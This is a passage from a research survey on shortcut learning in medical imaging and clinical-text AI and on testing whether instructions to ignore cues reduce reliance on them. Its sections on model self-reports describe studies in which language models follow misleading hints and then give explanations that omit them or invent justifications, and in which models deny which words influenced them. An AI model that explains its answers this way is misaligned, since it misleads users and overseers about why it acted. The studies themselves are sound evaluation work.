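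The shortcut was not inevitable. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The test was somewhat easier to pass in this case because fewer facts about each patient were available to match on. But the Australian model also had about twice as many training films, and fractures were four times as common among them. Another network first cropped each film around the hip joint, so the fracture model received that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. When a model can detect the fracture itself, information about the scanner adds much less to its predictions.

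The instruction "ignore the priority of the order" is also hard to define for a model reading an X-ray, because the priority is not on the film. The model would have to infer it from other features, perhaps those produced by the emergency department's scanner or by the way a patient in pain lies on the table, and then discount those features, some of which may be signs of a fracture. Matching at least makes the instruction testable. A model ignores the care variables if it still separates fractures from non-fractures among patients who received similar care. This test applies to groups of patients, so it can't show whether the scanner influenced a particular answer.

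Even where care variables are valid evidence, a radiologist may want a model to leave them out. A radiologist who knows that a patient is 80 and has fallen may count those facts twice, without realizing that the model's score already includes them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a rule that combined the image score with the other facts as if they were independent. Its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on all the data together. The loss is small, but double counting also makes an individual score harder to interpret.

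### Beer, refried beans and the knee

In the hip study, the original films contained some real evidence of fracture. A study of knee X-rays shows shortcut learning more clearly, because nobody expects a knee X-ray to hold evidence about diet. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how a team led by the surgeon Peter Schilling trained networks on films from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These scores are modest, but published models of real clinical outcomes sometimes do no better.

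The network probably predicted these habits partly by recognising where each X-ray was taken. In an earlier study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, the same team (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) identified with over 95 per cent accuracy which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed considerably between centres. If people near one centre eat more beans, a network that recognises the centre can predict bean-eating better than chance. Men and women also differ in their drinking habits and knee size, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from anatomy.

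Schilling's team tried to remove these influences, with only marginal success. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth Health that when the team stopped the network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Even the year of the X-ray was predictable from the image.

This substitution happened during training, so telling a promptable model to ignore the clinical centre would not make it learn the year instead. But its weights may already hold both associations. The model could then follow the instruction and still use the year, the machine and the patient's build, which are all correlated with the centre. A user could try a more general instruction, "use only features that bear on the question". If the question is whether a patient consumes beer or beans, the model should respond to that instruction by declining to answer.

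### Race in images that radiologists cannot read it from

An instruction can easily name race, but no radiologist can say where it appears on an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT at outside hospitals, and 0.81 on mammograms in an internal test.

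The researchers mostly failed to find an ordinary explanation. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which carry much of the information about bone density, left the AUC at around 0.95.

They also degraded the images. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. When they filtered out everything but fine texture, the network still did well on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports results for chest X-rays divided into nine squares. Networks trained with any one square blanked out had AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88 for squares in the top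 and middle rows, and 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row. The single-square results are stronger evidence of a diffuse cue than the grid in the pneumonia study, because each network received only its own square.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it could be impossible to make a model "colorblind" by removing racial information from images. This is a serious objection to cropping and filtering, but a weaker one to an instruction, which does not have to remove anything.

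Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The network had therefore encoded race although it was not trained to, but the experiment cannot establish that it used race to detect disease. The 2022 paper acknowledges that it found no new disparities in performance. It combines its results with other studies' findings of unequal error rates to suggest that models use race.

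*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* gives a different account of where the signal comes from. It examined networks that predicted age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly between institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. Heart ultrasound may differ from chest X-rays in this respect. But if race prediction does rely on such characteristics, a model told to ignore race might comply in some sense and still treat the groups differently by using those characteristics.

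A user could not easily check whether a model was using a patient's race. Researchers tested the effect of ink on a mole by photographing the same lesion with and without it. Nobody can take a second X-ray of the same patient with only race changed. Nobody can reliably edit the original X-ray to change it either, because the features that carry race are unknown.

### Laboratory signatures in pathology slides

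Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue. Laboratories differ in how they fix the tissue, stain it with the dyes hematoxylin and eosin, and scan it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals. For six kinds of cancer, a network identified the contributing hospital with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. A model given the patients' clinical characteristics instead reached only 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the network's performance.

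Colour is the most obvious clue to which hospital a slide came from, and pathology software often adjusts slides to a common palette. Howard and colleagues found that the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 after every such adjustment they tried, including conversion to grey. The adjustments hardly affected the differences in texture. An instruction to ignore the colour of the stain would therefore have covered only part of the hospital signature and missed much of the rest.

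The signature also inflated results. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, such as mutations and cancer stage. They tested each network twice, once with slides from the same hospitals in both the training and test sets, and once with each hospital's slides in only one of the sets. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under the looser test, 51 had a lower AUC under the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. Across all 58 features, AUC fell by an average of 0.069. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of that drop may reflect real biological patterns that did not carry over to other hospitals.

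Since then, pathology has moved to foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of unlabeled slides. They turn each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other software uses to make a diagnosis. Most are image networks that cannot take instructions. Training on larger and more varied data has so far only partly removed the laboratory's signature.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five kinds of cancer and five medical centres. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is the number of those neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, totalled over all patches. An index of 0.74, the value for a model called Phikon-v2,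 means that for every 100 neighbours from the same centre there were only 74 with the same cancer. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2.

A simple statistical model trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre correctly 99.3 per cent of the time and the cancer type 83 per cent of the time. To investigate wrong diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues used a different classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When this classifier chose the wrong cancer using Phikon-v2's embeddings, more than 95 per cent of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the fifth expected by chance. The centre was therefore contributing to wrong answers, at least for this kind of classifier.

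Later work has confirmed the pattern in more models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues' evaluation of 20 foundation models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a version of the index with a maximum of 1. That evaluation became a public benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still describes sensitivity to staining and scanning as a central weakness of these models.

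This weakness is shrinking, however. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported that further training raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with most ending near 0.9. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found several fairly robust, particularly after training that included a few slides with varied stains.

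Pathology has an advantage over the X-ray studies because a laboratory can put the same slide through two scanners. "Ignore the scanner" therefore means that the model should give the same answer for both scans. "Ignore the hospital" is still vague, because it also covers which patients the hospital treats.

### Whether a capable model needs to be told where the cue lies

A model might be able to ignore a cue that nobody can point out to it, although the argument so far has assumed otherwise. People can follow an instruction such as "disregard the accent" without being able to list the sounds that make up an accent. Image networks clearly pick up hospital and laboratory signatures that people overlook, and a capable promptable model might connect the word "stain" or "scanner" to such a signature without help.

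Some evidence suggests that general models encode these signatures even without medical training. *Biased data, biased AI*, a 2023 study of 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions, used a network trained only on non-medical images. The researchers then trained a classifier on the network's internal features, using slides labelled by institution, and it identified the institution 70 per cent of the time. A promptable model usually has no such labels, so it may encode a difference between two slides but have no way to attribute it to the laboratory rather than the tumour.

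*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support for the reply. The researchers gave images of tissue patches to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, and told it to describe only biological characteristics, such as cell shape, and to leave out stain colour and brightness. A second model turned each description into an embedding, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to tell tumour from normal tissue.

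The hardest test resembles the two-hospital example with the case loads swapped. In the training set, all 3,200 normal patches came from one Dutch hospital and all 3,200 tumour patches from another. In the test set, the normal patches came from the second hospital and the tumour patches from the first. The AUC was almost zero, far worse than guessing, with embeddings from ordinary pathology models and no colour adjustment, but close to perfect with embeddings from the written descriptions.

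Results were worse on a second dataset, of lung cancer slides from three sources. Every method's performance fell as the link between source and tissue grew stronger, and only the written descriptions kept an AUC above 0.5 in the extreme case. Evidently, either the descriptions still contained some information about the source despite the prompt, or the tumours differed between sources. Two open-weight models did worse than Gemini in the same role, which fits the idea that model capability matters.

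The prompt's instruction about stain may in a sense have prevented a shortcut, but it was not the only thing that kept the laboratory's signature away from the classifier. A paragraph about cell shapes contains far less detail than the image, and would lose most of the fine texture whether or not the prompt mentioned stain. Comparing the same system with and without the words about stain would separate the two effects. The classifier also learned its task from the finished descriptions, in which the cue was faint. Gemini never had to override an association between hospital and tumour in its own weights, as a model fine-tuned on the lopsided slides would.

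Relying on written descriptions also has drawbacks. On the lung slides, some ordinary pathology models were more accurate than the text-based system when the training and test patches came from the same sources. De Jong and colleagues note that foundation models can detect some genetic features of tumours that pathologists struggle to see on a stained slide. A model limited to what it can describe in a pathologist's vocabulary might miss those features.

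The reply is therefore strongest where the cue has a familiar name and the disease has a familiar appearance, as with stain and tumour cells. It is weaker for the priority of an order or the race of a patient, because neither the user nor the medical literature can describe what the cue looks like. Capable models may recognise such cues anyway, but a model that can correctly identify which hospital an image came from may still be unable to ignore the hospital when making a diagnosis.

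### When the label itself is at fault

In the cases above, the label was meant to record what the developers wanted to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial algorithm whose label recorded something else. Health systems in the United States used it to find the patients with the greatest health needs and give them extra care, but it predicted future medical costs, which are easier to obtain from records. Although race was not an input, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same level of need.

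Suppose two patients have the same three chronic illnesses, but the health system will spend $10,000 on the first next year and $7,000 on the second, because the second has more trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, and its loss function will not penalize it for doing so.

An instruction to ignore race would have changed nothing, because race was not an input to the algorithm. An instruction to ignore anything that correlates with race would have been closer, but it would have made the algorithm worse at its stated task, because past spending and past appointments are valid evidence about future cost. The algorithm would also still have been predicting cost. One could instead tell a promptable model to estimate how ill a patient is, not how much the patient will cost. That might well help, but it changes what the model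 predicts rather than suppressing a cue.

External validation would not have caught the error either if the new hospital also recorded cost as the outcome and spent less on its Black patients. Finding the error required comparing the scores with a direct measure of illness.

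## How to tell whether a model has stopped relying on a cue

Suppose a hospital tells a promptable model to ignore chest drains, and the model's next hundred reports don't mention them. The model may have stopped writing about drains, stopped representing them internally, or stopped basing its answers on them. Only the last change avoids the shortcut failure, but the reports could look the same in all three cases.

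### Mentioning, encoding and relying

Fel and colleagues distinguish expressing a concept from relying on it. A model expresses a concept if the concept appears in its output or internal activity. Expression and reliance can each occur without the other. A model has to rely on recognising harm to refuse a harmful request, but its reply should contain nothing harmful. A model could also mention a chest drain in its report and still give the same answer about the pneumothorax as it would without the drain.

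Networks can also keep encoding a cue they no longer use. Fel and colleagues trained image networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Accuracy after ordinary training was 51.6 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalising reliance on the background during training raised this to 93–97.7 per cent. With three of the penalties, a simple detector could still identify the background almost perfectly from the network's internal activity.

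It is much harder to prove that a network does not encode a cue, because a detector can fail while the information is still there. In another version of the experiment, the researchers erased the background from a middle layer of the network. A newly fitted linear detector, which can only add up weighted signals, then had an AUC of 0.59, not far above guessing. But a more flexible detector still had an AUC above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within two layers.

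A few experiments have tested whether instructions alone can change what a model encodes. Researchers told language models not to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, but more strongly than at baseline. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues, in which the instruction made the word no more detectable than if nobody had mentioned it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a vision-language model while it described a picture. At some layers, the model's activity matched the concept more closely after "imagine" than after "do not think about" for 95 to 99 per cent of concepts.

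Instructions evidently can change a model's representations, but the words in these experiments were unrelated to the task. A model told to ignore a chest drain still has to represent it, so a trace of the drain in the model's activity is not evidence that the instruction failed.

### Measuring the cue effect

A tester can measure what an instruction does to a model's reliance on a cue in four steps:

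1. Make two versions of each case that differ only in the cue. If the change is a digital edit, make a similar edit elsewhere in the image as a control.
2. Give both versions to the same model, once without the instruction and once with it, and keep the rest of the prompt identical.
3. Repeat each run, because a promptable model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
4. Calculate the percentage of positive answers in each of the four conditions.

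The cue effect is then a subtraction, done once without the instruction and once with it:

cue effect = % positive with the cue − % positive without the cue

share removed = 1 − (cue effect with the instruction ÷ cue effect without it)

A share of 1 means the instruction eliminated the cue's effect, and 0 means it left the effect unchanged. A negative share means the instruction made the model rely on the cue more. A share above 1 means the model overcorrected, and the marker now makes it more likely to answer "no". The share is undefined if the cue had no effect to begin with.

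*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the same subtraction for written questions, where the cue is a sentence reporting that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The runs without the cue are essential but easy to skip. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a small model agreed with the cue on 95 of 100 questions, but it had already given the same answer to 37 of those without the cue, so the cue changed 58 answers.

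*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many repeats a clear result takes. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They count an edit as changing a behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moves the rate by 15 or less. Those thresholds suit obvious causes, but a hospital marker that raised positive answers by 20 points would fall between them and would matter a great deal to patients.

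The subtraction can also miss reliance. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out that information registers as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. For example, a model that already answers "yes" because a pneumothorax is obvious will still answer "yes" when a drain is added. Borderline cases are more revealing, and so are the model's probabilities where they are available. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a marker changes ten answers from "no" to "yes" and ten others from "yes" to "no", the cue effect is zero although the model relied on the marker 20 times, so a tester should count the individual changes as well.

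None of this measures selectivity, which is whether the model still uses the cue where it is valid evidence. A drain is misleading evidence about whether an untreated patient has a pneumothorax, but good evidence about whether a patient has had treatment for one. A tester could ask both questions about the same films and calculate:

selectivity = share removed where the cue misleads − share removed where it is valid

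A model that ignores the drain only where it misleads scores 1, and one that ignores it for both questions scores 0.

The choice of test cases also affects whether an instruction appears to work. *CounterCount* (2026) tested whether vision-language models count what a picture shows or what they expect it to show. The researchers warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. The warning made little difference on ordinary images. On altered ones it raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, but only to 53.8 per cent, while people scored about 97.5 per cent with or without it. A test using only ordinary images would have missed this improvement, but reporting only the improvement would have hidden that the models still miscounted nearly half of the altered images on average.

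### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a developer takes 100 chest X-rays, makes a copy of each with a hospital marker in the corner, and asks a model whether each image shows pneumonia. The developer then repeats the test with an instruction to ignore the marker.

| | Positive with marker | Positive without marker | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
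| "Ignore the marker" | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Change | −25 points | −10 points | −15 points |

The instruction removed 1 − 5/20, or 75 per cent, of the marker's effect. Positive answers also fell by 10 points on films with no marker, because the instruction made the model more reluctant to answer "yes" in general. A developer who tested only the marked films would have seen a fall of 25 points and might have attributed all of it to the model ignoring the marker.

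The 75 per cent may also partly reflect that reluctance. Suppose the instruction had only made the model withdraw a quarter of its positive answers, whether or not the film was marked. The rate would have fallen from 40 to 30 per cent on the unmarked films, as it did, and from 60 to 45 per cent on the marked ones. The cue effect would have fallen from 20 points to 15, even though the rate on marked films would still have been one and a half times the rate on unmarked ones. On that assumption, reluctance explains a third of the 15-point reduction in the cue effect. If reluctance instead took 10 points off both rates, it explains none of the reduction. The four percentages are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

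The developer can also tell the model to ignore something that appears in none of the films, such as a wristwatch, so that any fall in positive answers would come from the warning itself. The developer also needs the correct diagnoses, because an instruction that made the model answer "no" to every question would reduce the cue effect to zero and score 100 per cent. The instruction helped if the ten positives lost on the unmarked films were false alarms, but it did harm if those patients had pneumonia.

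A hundred films are probably too few in any case. Suppose that, under the instruction, adding the marker turned 10 answers from "no" to "yes" and 5 from "yes" to "no". The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 5-point effect would run from about −3 to 13 points. Even if the original 20-point effect were exact, the instruction could have removed anything from under 40 per cent of it to all of it.

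### What a model's own account is worth

Asking the model whether the marker influenced it, or reading its explanation, would be far easier. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested how much such explanations leave out. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions accompanied by misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. These models write out their reasoning before the answer that a user sees. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint.

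| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

In about two thirds of these responses, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. This share ranged from 19.6 per cent for one model to 94.7 per cent for another. Many of these answers were just a letter, but others were misleading. In response to a question about diabetic patients with catheters, for example, DeepSeek-R1 justified the hinted option with a biological mechanism that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

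The exact shares are uncertain because a keyword search misses paraphrases, and words on Young's list such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for other reasons. The 10,506 responses may also include some in which the model would have chosen the same wrong option without a hint.

An explanation that names the cue is not much more reassuring than one that doesn't. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) recorded whether a model followed a misleading cue and whether it mentioned the cue. Their main test used 50 scenes in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, had correctly named the colour of a polygon without any cue. They asked again after marking the image to suggest a wrong colour, and in a further version they added a written hint suggesting the same wrong colour.

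| Cue | Chose the suggested wrong colour | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

A developer who tracked only the errors where the model did not mention the cue would have recorded a large improvement, even though the model got slightly worse. The written hint made the cue both stronger and easier to mention, so the test does not show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it. Most explanations that mentioned the hint did not mention the marks on the image.

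Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried prompting models to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cue. On 40 of the polygon scenes, this reduced the errors in which the cue went unmentioned from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven and fell in three. In small tests of commercial models, GPT-6 Luna followed the cue on 19 of 22 questions about pictures' style and similarity and never mentioned it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed it in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned it every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed it for only 2 of 49 recoloured photographs, so a cue that misleads one model on one task may have little effect on another model or task.

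Asking a model directly whether it relies on a cue can also give a wrong answer. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted one earlier word at a time from a model's reasoning and checked whether its most likely next word changed. When it did, they showed the same model the passage with the deleted word restored and marked, and asked whether deleting it would change the next word. Depending on the model and the set of questions, two Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31.3 to 79.7 per cent of these words, and two Gemma models did so for 10.7 to 46.4 per cent.

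Many of these influences were trivial. In one example, deleting "and" changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant", two words that had been almost equally probable. Human annotators reviewed 150 of the words whose influence one model had denied and judged 87 per cent superfluous to the reasoning. The researchers also tested how words in the prompt influenced whole responses, and found denial rates of 9.1 to 68.0 per cent. That result is weaker, because they told the model in their question that common function words are almost always filler.

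The models' judgments did contain useful information. The smallest model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 72.3 to 81.2 per cent when Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential of the prompt words it had judged irrelevant. Accuracy fell to 44.2 per cent when they suppressed the most influential word regardless of the model's judgment. The model seems to have been better at identifying which words should affect its answers than which words did. That is a serious weakness in an audit, because a shortcut is a cue that affects a model's answers when it shouldn't.

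In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical findings behind each answer. They then removed each finding from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3 per cent of the findings, or 21.2 per cent when the original answer was correct and 39.8 per cent when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts. But a correct diagnosis often rests on several findings that agree, so removing one leaves enough evidence for the same answer. The low figure therefore does not establish that the models had ignored the findings they listed.

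An explanation that omits an influential cue is more worrying. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, a much older model, 100 times to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the second candidate, a woman, 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the second candidate 30 per cent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender, despite this 44-point effect. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) describes an earlier study that added cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion to questions about chest X-rays, and found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

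### When the instruction is to disregard a framing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether an instruction could stop irrelevant wording from influencing a model's account of itself. Four commercial models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and at each step they rated their own strain from 1 to 7. One available tool was described as resetting the model's processing to a neutral state, but it did nothing. Immediately after using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. Szeider then repeated the test, instructing the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic.

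| Model | Change in rating, no instruction | Change in rating, told to disregard the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.12 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | never used the tool |

The instruction failed in Gemini and Grok. One unusual run inflated Gemini's figure of −2.41, but the plain average of −1.71 is still no improvement. The share removed in Grok was 19 per cent, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 and Claude cannot be counted as successes, because GPT-5.1 used the tool only 16 times under the instruction, too few to tell, and Claude never used it, so how its ratings would have changed is unknown.

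These were ratings of a model's own state, which have no correct value to check against, and a diagnosis might be easier to protect from irrelevant wording. The result is still evidence against using self-reports to check whether a model followed an instruction. Telling a model to ignore a marker suggests the sentence "I ignored the marker", and the model may repeat it whether or not the marker affected its answer.

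### Looking inside the model instead

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, which a hospital might trust more than the model's own account. An AI agent read a model's response, with or without help from a tool, and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed whether one caused the other.

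The researchers also trained models to predict how such changes would affect their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the effects just as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own answers.

This hardly matters for most prompts, because anyone can edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation with several such experiments costs one to two dollars. Adding ink or a corner marker to a medical image is not much harder. But cues such as race cannot be edited this way, and Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure as a bad sign for cases without a clean comparison.

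## Instructions to ignore details in clinical text

Written cases are the easiest place to test whether an instruction to ignore a cue reduces reliance on it, because a researcher can delete a sentence or change "he" to "she" and leave every other word alone.

Researchers told models to ignore irrelevant details before anyone applied the approach to medicine. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems, and models solved far fewer of them. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made the drop in accuracy smaller. Irrelevant details are harder to identify in clinical notes, because a detail that is irrelevant to one question about a patient may matter for the next.

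### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

Hospital notes often include a short "social history" of the patient's habits. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked language models to read such notes and classify each patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. They counted false positives, patients with no recorded drug use whom the model labeled as current or past users. Meta's open-weight model Llama-70B made this mistake on 66.2 per cent of the notes that recorded drinking and 28.8 per cent of the others.

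The researchers then added a warning to the prompt, telling the model to "never assume one behavior implies another", to "extract only explicitly stated information", and to answer "none" if the note did not mention the matter. They also tried three worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and deleting the mentions of alcohol from the notes.

| Llama-70B | False positives, drinking recorded | False positives, no drinking recorded | Gap |
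|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 points |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 points |
| Warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 points |
| Task instructions only, alcohol deleted | 55.2% | 25.2% | 29.9 points |

The warning prevented many errors, but the gap in false-positive rates between notes with and without drinking barely changed. Llama-70B reported drug use less often in general. The warning removed 81 per cent of the false positives on notes with no drinking recorded but only 39 per cent on notes with drinking, where the shortcut applied. The percentages are consistent with totals of 145 and 222 notes, which would give each gap a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the gap may still have narrowed modestly.

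Deleting the alcohol mentions measures the cue's effect more directly. It lowered the false positive rate on the drinkers' notes by 11 points, to 55.2 per cent. A model that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore alcohol should have had about the same rate. The warning lowered the rate to 40.7 per cent, so more than half of its benefit must have come from something else. Deleting the mentions of smoking from these notes lowered the rate by only 2 points, so smoking does not explain the rest.

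The deletion test also shows that most of the 37-point gap was not due to the word "alcohol". Drinkers' notes probably differ in other ways, perhaps by including more about drugs. It is unknown whether the warning reduced the effect of the cue itself, because Sakib and colleagues report deletion results only without the warning.

Even the 25-point fall in false positives on drinkers' notes may overstate the warning's effect. The paper's appendix describes the step-by-step prompt as building on the three worked examples, but leaves unclear whether the warning prompt also included them. If it did, the fair comparison is with the three-example prompt, and the warning lowered false positives by less than 8 points. The smoking results raise the same doubt, because the gap narrowed from 31.4 points to 18.4 both with the warning and with the three examples alone.

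The warning's effect differed greatly between two other models. Compared with the three-example prompt, it cut false positives on drinkers' notes from 62.8 to 34.4 per cent in Qwen-72B, but only from 66.9 to 62.8 per cent in a version of Llama adapted for medicine. The researchers don't report how often the models missed drug use, so it is unknown how many of those misses the warning caused.

### Rich and poor patients with the same seizures

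Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested six leading models of late 2025 on two fictional epilepsy cases. In the first, a 32-year-old has had three episodes of collapsing and shaking, but the brain scan and the recording of brain activity are normal. One version describes the patient as a male banker from Texas, and the other as an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothing. An answer counted as correct if it gave epilepsy as the main diagnosis. In the second case, a patient already on medication has had another seizure, and the correct answer was to adjust the treatment.

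The instruction asked the model to consider the case "after all irrelevant facts are removed". The researchers ran each version ten times per model, with and without the instruction, for 480 responses in all. The gap in accuracy between the rich and the poor patient fell from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Those averages conceal very different results:

| Correct answers, rich / poor patient | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, instruction |
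|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 70% / 0% | 80% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 30% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 20% | 70% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% / 0% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 30% | 30% / 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% / 0% | 80% / 30% | 0% / 10% | 20% / 0% |

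The instruction worked as intended for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini went from never diagnosing epilepsy in the poor patient to always diagnosing it, a change that is unlikely to be chance even with only ten runs. Excluding these two models, the diagnostic gap narrows only from 42.5 to 40 points.

The average treatment gap without them rises from 12.5 to 15 points, but this is misleading because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Sonnet's gap shrank from 80 points to 10, while Grok and Kimi went from doing slightly better on the poor patient to doing better on the rich one.

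A smaller gap is not always an improvement. Grok's diagnostic gap nearly vanished because Grok stopped diagnosing epilepsy in the rich patient. Opus had no gap to begin with because it was wrong every time. Some of the apparent harm may be chance, since Sonnet's fall from 30 per cent to 0 on the poor patient is a difference of three answers out of ten.

The experiment can't show which cue the successful models ignored. The two patients differ in wealth, sex, origin, immigration status and cleanliness, and the instruction names none of these, so each model had to classify them as relevant or irrelevant. Sex is arguably relevant, because functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but don't come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain, are more common in women. A doctor might therefore treat the patient's sex as weak evidence. Changing one detail at a time would separate prejudice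 about dirty clothes from a defensible inference based on sex.

There were also only two cases. Running one case ten times measures how consistently a model answers it, not how the instruction would work on other patients.

### Larger tests of sex and race

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a far larger test, with 374,275 responses from five models. The task was triage, in which an emergency department gives each patient an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They built 9,346 pairs of short cases from real emergency records. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name, and a pair counted as a flip if the model gave the two cases different levels.

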